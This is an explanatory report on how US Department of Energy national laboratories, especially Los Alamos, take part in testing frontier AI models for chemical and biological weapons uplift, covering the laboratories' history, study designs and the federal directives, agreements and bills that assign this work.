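# US Department of Energy National Laboratories in AI Chemical and Biological Evaluation

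## What the national laboratories are and what they are asked to test

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which do work ranging from particle physics to maintaining nuclear weapons. One of them, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. It now also helps assess whether an advanced AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2024 the laboratory announced a joint study with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and described it as the first experiment to test such models in a laboratory setting (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). That October a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, divided the testing of AI for chemical, biological and other risks among US agencies.

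### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the government owns the site, and a contractor runs it and employs the staff. DOE itself operates the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The contractors are universities, companies and nonprofits, often in partnership. For example, Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, consists of the research nonprofit Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California.

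US procurement rules class the 16 laboratories as federally funded research and development centers. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) traces the arrangement to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists quickly and its own hiring rules made that difficult. Contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay and recruitment. The relationship is meant to be long-term, and one company has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. The centers may see government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose their activities to the agency that sponsors them, and they may not use their special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These terms suit a tester that must handle both state secrets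 and a company's trade secrets.

Each laboratory answers to an office within the Department of Energy (DOE). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the laboratories are currently divided among these offices in *DOE Project Streamlining* (2026). DOE's *Office of Science Laboratories* identifies the one laboratory that the government runs itself.

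| Responsible office | Laboratories | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | Fundamental physical science |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | Nuclear weapons and nonproliferation |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | Idaho | Nuclear energy |
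| Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation | National Laboratory of the Rockies | Energy sources, storage and transport |
| Office of Environmental Management | Savannah River | Environmental and national security research |
| DOE directly | National Energy Technology Laboratory | Fossil energy and carbon management |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. Congress created it in 2000, partly because of concerns about security in the nuclear weapons complex, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Its roughly 2,000 federal employees oversee contractors at eight sites, who number about 59,000 according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). Los Alamos and Livermore have between them designed the nuclear part of every US warhead, and Sandia has designed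 the parts that arm, fuze and fire it. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the three laboratories now use computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether the warheads would work.

The science laboratories mostly do open research. Some, like Fermilab, serve a single field, and others, like Argonne, cover many. The division between science and NNSA laboratories is not strict, since Pacific Northwest, a science laboratory, also works for NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security.

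### Why a nuclear weapons laboratory does biology

NNSA lists four missions, none of them in biology: maintaining the warheads, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, countering nuclear terrorism and supplying reactors to the Navy. Biology came to Los Alamos because the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, needed to know how radiation affected its workers, soldiers and anyone else exposed. *The Blueprint of Living Things* (McDonald, 2026), a history in the laboratory's magazine, describes "Plastic Man", a life-sized dummy from the 1950s that held real bone and tissue samples for whole-body radiation studies.

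After biologists learned the structure of DNA, research on radiation damage turned to cells and molecules. In the 1960s Mack Fulwyler at Los Alamos built a device that counted and sorted single cells, the forerunner of machines now standard in hospitals and research laboratories. In 1979 the physicist Walter Goad and his team started a database of DNA sequences. It was renamed GenBank in 1982 and stayed at Los Alamos for another ten years before moving to the National Institutes of Health. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The beginning of LLNL's biomedical program* describes a similar path at Livermore, starting from a 1963 charter to study radiation and human health. The two laboratories together built libraries of human chromosomes.

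That experience enabled DOE to launch a genome initiative in 1987, and in 1990 it joined the National Institutes of Health in the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA. Los Alamos worked on chromosome 16 and parts of chromosome 5.

The same tools can tell one microbe from another, which helps in detecting biological weapons. Los Alamos Research Quarterly (2002) described a team that had worked for more than a decade on genetic "signatures" for detecting and tracing the bacteria behind anthrax, plague and botulism, in part with sequencing methods from the genome project. Most of the money for this biothreat work came through a chemical and biological program that belonged to NNSA until the new Department of Homeland Security took it over, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *BSL3 facility*. The laboratory still counts biological and chemical weapons among the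 threats it must anticipate, and in fiscal year 2023 it helped NNSA establish a Bioassurance Program, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Biosecurity and Emerging Threats Preparedness*. So when the question of AI and biological weapons arose, Los Alamos already employed people who had spent their careers working on the threat of biological weapons.

### How biological and chemical risk differ from nuclear risk

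A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and advice cannot substitute for either. Making these materials requires an industry. By the end of the 1980s, the US weapons complex employed more than 115,000 people at 14 facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Governments guard and track the material. Much of the information is also secret, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats facts about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data".

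Biology lacks the controls on materials and information that apply to nuclear weapons. Biological threats start from things that occur in nature, and people of modest means can get the equipment and reagents, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the only laboratory study of this kind that Los Alamos has published. The literature is mostly open, for good reason. GenBank now holds more than 4.7 billion sequences from over half a million species, and Los Alamos, which guards the designs of bombs, also shares genome databases on HIV, influenza and ebolavirus that help researchers design vaccines. Chemistry is closer to biology than to nuclear physics in this respect. International rules restrict some chemicals, but many of the ingredients and nearly all of the equipment have ordinary industrial uses.

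This changes what evaluators need to test for in an AI model. A model could do nuclear harm simply by stating a secret, but in biology most of the relevant facts are already in libraries. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that an untrained person is stopped largely by a lack of skill.

Specialists call much of this skill tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, while a beginner following a recipe that calls for kneading "until smooth" stops too early. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare model-written instructions to a good recipe book, which does not make its owner a great chef.

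*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, objects that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The paper draws on some 60 years of collective laboratory experience. The disagreement is partly about which route is meant, since a procedure that defeats most beginners shows little about an easier one. It also affects how to interpret a test, because a finding that AI adds nothing would offer little reassurance if beginners can learn the necessary skills without help.

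### The question and its vocabulary

The laboratories are asked to test whether a frontier model that can describe a procedure can also help an untrained person carry it out. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones are released. ChatGPT-4o qualified when Los Alamos announced its study in 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies in late 2026.

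Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI model over what the same kind of people can do without it. Suppose twenty people who have never baked each try to make a loaf of bread. Ten may use only the web, and the other ten may also use a chatbot. If three people in the first group succeed and six in the second, the difference is the chatbot's uplift. The first group is the control group, which is needed to tell whether the chatbot helped or the recipe was just easy.

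Published work defines "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues make a further distinction that matters for all of Los Alamos's work. They call it "real uplift" when a model gives a beginner the practical skill to perform a complex task competently, as distinct from uplift in knowledge, which only helps the person describe the task better.

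Measuring real uplift requires a wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals. Because nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, it also requires a proxy task, a harmless procedure that uses some of the skills a dangerous one would need. In the Los Alamos study, volunteers tried to get common bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The weapons laboratories already use a similar approach in physics. To learn how plutonium behaves, their physicists shock a stand-in metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

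### Three ways to test a model

The least expensive tests involve no human participants. Evaluators put questions to the model and score its answers, and they can repeat this for every new release. LAB-Bench, for instance, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Newer tests more closely resemble laboratory work but still involve no physical experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory workflow on three benign organisms. Such tests measure what a model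 knows and, increasingly, what it can plan, but not whether a beginner would ask it the right questions. Many are also becoming too easy to distinguish between good models, which all score near the maximum, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, observes.

Written tests with human participants address the first of those gaps. People with and without a model answer questions or draw up plans, and evaluators compare the two groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people existing benchmarks for models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience took the computer-based ones. According to the Los Alamos announcement, the research team had found in written tasks, before its lab work, that GPT-4 gave "a mild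 uplift" in information that could lead to a biological threat. But such studies don't test whether participants can do the physical work, such as finding the right bottle or keeping a culture alive.

Hands-on trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The investigators randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They blocked chatbots for the control group, though four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools.

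Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. People with AI did get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked. The investigators later added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

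The models in that trial had done well on biology benchmarks, so the result is good evidence that a high score does not automatically translate into success in the lab. It is weaker evidence that participants' poor lab skills were the reason, because Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so the trial does not establish what a beginner could do with a current model.

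A single uplift figure also doesn't show whom the model is helping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should not compare numbers across written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and should report them separately by type of user. A lone beginner may gain information and troubleshooting help but still fail at the physical work. An organized group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into something usable. A state program is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, but because it has specialists and automated laboratories, even a small gain could matter more. The Los Alamos researchers designed their experiment with the lone beginner in mind.

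## How testing AI became a task of the laboratories

The laboratories' role in testing AI rests mainly on presidential directives and on agreements between government departments. A president can issue a directive without asking Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. President Trump canceled the earliest of these directives, Executive Order 14110, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

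### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, a little over eight months before Los Alamos announced its study with OpenAI. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to draw up a plan for AI evaluation tools and "testbeds", facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable tests (White House, 2023). The Secretary also had to carry out the plan, as far as the law and available money allowed. At a minimum, DOE had to develop tools for judging whether a model's outputs might represent "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards".

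From the start, DOE's task included biology and chemistry as well as nuclear weapons. Its evaluation tools also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those available at the time. DOE could do this work only to guard against threats in these areas, and it also had to develop guardrails to reduce them. Section 4.1(b) gave the duty to the Secretary without naming any laboratory, so the Secretary could decide which parts of the department would do the work.

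The instruction concerns what a model can produce, which evaluators can test without human participants. Elsewhere, the order comes close to describing uplift. One of its examples of a dangerous capability is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Other agencies received related tasks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons, focusing particularly on biology. It had to consult experts at DOE and elsewhere, and recommend to the President how to regulate or oversee the models concerned. The Commerce Department had to make developers of the largest models report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results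 on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

None of these provisions entitled DOE to test a company's model. Companies had to report to Commerce, and DOE only had to consult them "as appropriate". A laboratory therefore needed the developer's consent to test a frontier model.

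The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. That day, the White House published a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which linked to a DOE page on the department's AI testbeds. The link is evidence that DOE had a testbed program, but not that anyone had used it to test a model for chemical or biological risk.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, so its instruction to the Secretary of Energy is no longer binding. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

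### How NSM-25 divided the work

Biden gave more detailed instructions in NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 24, 2024. It gave a central role to the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table shows who was responsible for each kind of test, with the memorandum's deadlines converted into dates.

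| Risk | Kind of test | Responsible | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry, cyber and autonomous behavior | Unclassified | AI Safety Institute | Preliminary tests of at least two models by April 22, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Classified and unclassified | DOE, mainly through NNSA | Testing capability by February 21, 2025, and initial evaluations by April 22 |
| Offensive cyber operations | Classified | National Security Agency | Testing capability by February 21, 2025 |
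| Biology and chemistry | Classified | DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute jointly | Roadmap by May 22, 2025, and DOE pilot project by July 21 |

DOE's nuclear task is the most detailed of these. NNSA had to seek to build systems that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. It had to write and update automated tests and give human testers a way to probe the models. It also needed the technical and legal means to bring a company's model into its facilities quickly and securely. NNSA had 30 days after receiving a model at a suitable classification level to complete an initial evaluation. The evaluation had to cover the model largely as its developer built it and, where appropriate, a version modified to perform better.

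No single agency was in charge of all biological and chemical testing. The AI Safety Institute led the unclassified tests, and the memorandum commits only "the United States Government" to advancing the classified ones. DOE, Homeland Security and the Institute were to plan the classified tests together, in consultation with the Department of Defense. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results, and DOE would start a pilot project to provide experts and facilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), issued the day after the memorandum, has DOE "lead" on nuclear and radiological risk but "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological threats.

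An unclassified biology experiment like the one at Los Alamos is therefore closest to the Institute's share of the work, even though the people and the laboratory are DOE's.

The Institute was also the government's main point of contact with AI developers, which made it the intermediary between the laboratories and the companies. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to give the Institute the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the Institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do. Both the Institute and DOE had to report to the President at least once a year, but DOE's required report covered only nuclear and radiological risk.

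The memorandum bound agencies but not companies. It describes the testing of developers' models as voluntary, and even the Institute's target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

The shortest deadline in this part of the memorandum was 120 days, which ended a month after Biden left office, so meeting all of the testing deadlines was up to the next administration.

### The Commerce agreement and the TRAINS Taskforce

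On October 30, 2024, six days after NSM-25, DOE and the Commerce Department announced a memorandum of understanding on testing AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) says they signed it "earlier this year". The agreement lets DOE and its laboratories lend staff expertise and technical capacity to the AI Safety Institute and NIST. One of its key focus areas is "developing classified evaluations of advanced AI models' chemical and biological risks". If they signed it before October, as the wording suggests, the two departments had agreed on classified chemical and biological testing before the President ordered it.

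The announcement describes what the departments "intend" to do and gives no deadline or budget. But it did settle how scientists employed by DOE's contractors could support tests led by another department, a question NSM-25 had left partly open.

On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced a standing group for the same purpose, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its founding members, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists them, included DOE and ten of its laboratories:

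- Argonne
- Brookhaven
- Idaho
- Lawrence Berkeley
- Lawrence Livermore
- Los Alamos
- Oak Ridge
- Pacific Northwest
- Sandia
- Savannah River

The Institute chaired the group, which included all three NNSA laboratories and five of the ten Office of Science laboratories. The other members were the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to work together to develop new tests, assess national security risks and conduct red-teaming exercises in fields that included chemical and biological security.

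The announcement does not assign risks to particular laboratories. Savannah River and Idaho, for example, may have joined for their nuclear expertise and done no work on biology. Membership in the taskforce shows that a laboratory was available to help, not that it has tested any particular model.

### What survived the change of administration

The status of NSM-25 is less clear than that of Order 14110. According to its first paragraph, the memorandum fulfills a directive in that order. Revoking the order removed the directive but did not by itself cancel the memorandum. In July 2026, AGORA's entry for it, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, still listed it as enacted. This is only modest evidence that agencies still follow it, because a president can change or withdraw a national security memorandum without telling the public. NSM-25 also has a classified annex.

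In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's updated announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, describes the TRAINS taskforce as still expanding under CAISI as of May 2026.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which broadly kept the earlier arrangement. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. The guide's summary of this provision does not name those agencies, though DOE is an obvious candidate. Separately, the plan directs DOE, CAISI and the National Security Council to assess what foreign frontier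 AI projects mean for US security, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

The laboratories' most visible route to frontier models is now through CAISI's agreements with companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, that testing could take place in classified environments and that other agencies could take part through the TRAINS taskforce. A laboratory on the taskforce could thus work on a model without signing its own agreement with the developer.

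DOE still describes chemical and biological testing of AI as part of its work. In December 2026 its web page *What is Super Intelligence?* described the department as "developing adversarial testing" of AI models, particularly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The page links this work to a strategy set out in executive orders and "National Security Memoranda", without naming NSM-25. The page is the clearest recent public evidence that DOE considers this testing its responsibility, but it reports no results.

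The page's age is also uncertain. Someone must have edited it in late 2026, because it calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term Trump instructed agencies to use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the editor may have done little more than replace one term with another, since the label "AI testbeds" remains just above a sentence about "SI testbeds".

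Two newer DOE projects involve AI but not its chemical or biological evaluation. In August 2026 NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE's Office of Science that covers biotechnology, quantum science and materials. According to Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, its purpose is to use AI to speed up research in these fields under the Genesis Mission, a White House science program. Bennet also mentions the 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce but does not say whether it is still in force. Livermore has worked with a DOE office on a platform for checking the security of AI models. The U.S. Department of Energy presents the platform as a service for energy companies.

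### Order 14409 and the September accord

On June 2, 2026, Trump issued his own directive on testing frontier models, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes a licensing requirement.

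The order does not mention biology, chemistry or DOE. DOE could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate", while the Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST. A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however useful it might be to someone making a pathogen. The order does not require tests for risks other than cyber, but the government could perhaps use the 30 days to run them on a model that did qualify, since the order does not expressly limit the access to cyber testing.

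The administration appears to have carried out the order in the same narrow sense. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on August 3 that officials had settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, likewise describes cybersecurity assessments. The White House had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so outsiders could not check whether it contained anything more.

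The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Such centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Sixteen of DOE's laboratories have the same legal status, but Liu names none of them as examples, only centers that already work with the defense and cybersecurity agencies. That choice makes sense for a test of hacking ability, but a similar proposal for biology would have more reason to include Los Alamos or Livermore.

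On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed and that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times also reports protections against unintended access to computer systems, and a ten-person board that Trump planned to create to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". These summaries mention no chemical or biological tests and no role for DOE, but they are weaker evidence than the full text of an order because a short news summary can leave out a clause on biology. Still, an accord built on companies' own controls and private auditors would not need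 a government laboratory to carry it out.

Commerce has continued to work on chemical risk outside these measures. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI, by then abbreviated CAISSI. In this case Commerce turned to a private partner for a type of tool that Order 14110 had called for DOE to develop.

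### A bill to put testing in DOE

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which would give DOE the legal power it has lacked. The bill would require DOE to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of becoming law. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

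DOE would offer classified testing, including attempts by expert red teams to bypass a model's safeguards, and would give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which it would update every year. It would also have to work out options for dealing with superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

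The bill never mentions biology or chemistry. The closest item on its list of incidents to test for is a hostile state, terrorist group or other enemy of the US government turning a model into a weapon. That would cover a terrorist group seeking a pathogen, but less clearly a lone beginner with no political aim. The bill also lacks the lower threshold that Order 14110 set for models trained on biological sequences, so a specialized biology model could go untested. It does not mention the national laboratories either, though DOE would probably rely on them. S. 4664, a bill on AI at DOE in the previous U.S. Congress, did define the laboratories, NNSA and testbeds.

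The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day senators introduced it. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no further action as of June 2026.

Much of the case for the bill would support compulsory testing by any department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts the bill with the existing "patchwork of voluntary commitments and agency guidance", and FedScoop presented it as a response to Trump's move away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The bill's stated aim is to give Congress test results on which to base regulation. The argument for choosing DOE is that these tests need secrecy and scientific expertise, which its laboratories already have. A contributor to a Federation of American Scientists publication likewise argued that tools developed by DOE could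 test and validate AI models already in wide use.

One objection to the bill is that it provides no new funding, as *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out. DOE would have to pay for the staff and computing power to test every model above the threshold from its existing budget. If it tested slowly, it could hold up releases or approve them without much scrutiny. There may also be a shortage of people. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary on AI policy in general, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

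The same blog post objects that the bill would create regulation indirectly. Although DOE would not formally become a regulator, a duty to hand over information, backed by fines, amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that the post predicts will grow. This description is fair, but whether it counts against the bill depends on whether one wants AI regulated. The bill could also hurt the laboratories' work, because developers now give them models voluntarily and may share less about how a model works with a department that can block its release.

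Concentrating the work in one department also creates a security risk. The contributor to the Federation's publication, who supported DOE's work on AI, warned that a frontier model trained on classified data could give adversaries a single point of attack. DOE would not need to train such a model to run the bill's tests, but holding the weights of every leading model would make it an attractive target for much the same reason. Liu's objection to the NSA's double role would also apply, since DOE would design the tests, run them and advise Congress on the rules. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DOE to arrange independent outside assessments, though only "to the extent feasible".

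## Staff, facilities and information that few others have

The usual argument for giving this testing to DOE, that its laboratories have things other testers lack, is only partly right for biology and chemistry. Los Alamos National Laboratory made the argument in July 2024, when it announced its study with OpenAI and wrote that DOE "has the unique data, leadership computing and workforce to tackle these challenges". Livermore, for example, works with chemical warfare agents, which very few laboratories do. But the published tests of AI models in these fields have made little use of anything so rare. The Los Alamos experiment ran mostly on ordinary bench equipment, and a chemistry test from Argonne and Livermore took its data from established chemical databases and patents.

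### People who know weapons and bench science

An evaluation needs experts from the start to decide what kind of attacker the test should represent and choose a suitable proxy task, and later to supervise the participants and judge the results. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise evaluators to begin by describing the attacker's motives and resources, because that description determines what to measure. If the attacker is a lone beginner, it may be enough to record whether participants finish the task. If the attacker would need a certain quantity of a substance, evaluators should measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant makes.

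People who have studied real weapons programs should be better at this kind of evaluation than biologists who have not, and the laboratories employ such people. For fiscal year 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to use its biosecurity spending to secure a base of technical experts "dedicated to national security concerns". It also planned to work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, to prepare for emergencies.

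The 2025 paper on the laboratory study has four authors. Tara Harvey and Phillip Mach, who ran the experiment, work in the laboratory's biochemistry and biotechnology group. Ethan Romero-Severson, a theoretical biologist, wrote the paper. Nick Generous, who obtained the funding, worked in two of the laboratory's national security offices. A technician checked beforehand that the procedure worked with the materials supplied, and specialists helped participants who got stuck.

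Los Alamos used its own scientists to test an AI model, but the paper describes skills that a good university biology department would also have. The paper reports no use of classified information and does not state whether knowledge of past weapons programs influenced the choice of task.

### The AI risk group at Los Alamos

The July 2024 announcement also introduced a new group at Los Alamos to study the benefits and risks of AI and promote its secure use. The laboratory calls it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI*, which compared the statements that the laboratory and OpenAI released that day, calls it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. That name probably comes from OpenAI, since the laboratory's statement uses the other. The names suggest slightly different jobs, because a threat assessment examines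 who might attack and how, while a technical assessment could be almost any test of an AI system.

The group's role in the study is also uncertain. Gizmodo reported that AIRTAG was coordinating the study, but in the laboratory's announcement Generous said only that the cooperation was a good example of the work AIRTAG was "trying to foster". The announcement does not give the group's size, budget or membership.

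By early 2025 Los Alamos also had a National Security AI Office, directed by Jason Pruet (insideHPC, *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the office's job as coordinating the laboratory's "many AI efforts", so testing models for weapons risks can be only part of it. Generous had joined the office by December 2025, when the study came out. The study lists the office among its authors' affiliations but does not mention AIRTAG, and it is unclear whether the office absorbed that group.

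Office staff close to the testing also write about defense strategy. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that current US defense programs, designed before machines were so capable, cannot alone protect the country from threats that AI makes possible.

### Biological containment

Laboratories in the United States work at one of four biosafety levels. Each level sets minimum requirements for working practices, safety equipment and the building, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness. A biosafety committee or other professionals choose the level for each project. Level 1 is for low-risk microbes, such as the strains of bacteria that students grow in class, and level 2 is for medium-risk ones. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal infections.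 Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus.

Livermore is the only DOE laboratory that official documents clearly show operating biosafety level 3 space. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Biosafety Laboratories* (2014) counted three level 3 laboratories there, totaling 640 square feet of research space. They are in Building 368, which a team of reviewers checked before it opened, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Management Pre-Start Review Final Report BSL-3 Facility*. Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted them because its work on countering biological weapons required infectious agents, "including those historically used for bioweapons", according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Construction and Operation of a Biosafety Level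 3 Facility at LLNL* (2008).

Los Alamos also built a level 3 facility but had not opened it by the 2014 audit. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Biosafety Level 3 Facility* describes a completed building with two level 3 suites of 312 square feet each. Litigation and a concern about earthquakes then kept the building closed for more than a decade. In 2014 the laboratory hoped to open it in February 2015. Searches found no later official statement of its status, so it is unclear whether Los Alamos has working level 3 space today.

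The other DOE laboratories seem to work mainly at lower levels. According to the 2014 audit, DOE sites primarily do research at levels 1 and 2, and Berkeley Lab's biosafety manual has an appendix on the criteria for those two levels. In an earlier audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General cited almost $5 million for projects related to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal controls, at five DOE laboratories. Not all five necessarily had level 3 space, because such projects usually begin with less harmful forms of an organism.

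Level 3 space is also fairly common elsewhere. When Los Alamos finished its building, it wrote that more than 300 level 3 facilities in the United States were already registered to work with select agents, though it considered its own the first designed to meet current security needs. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* later put the number of high-containment laboratories in the federal select agent program at 276.

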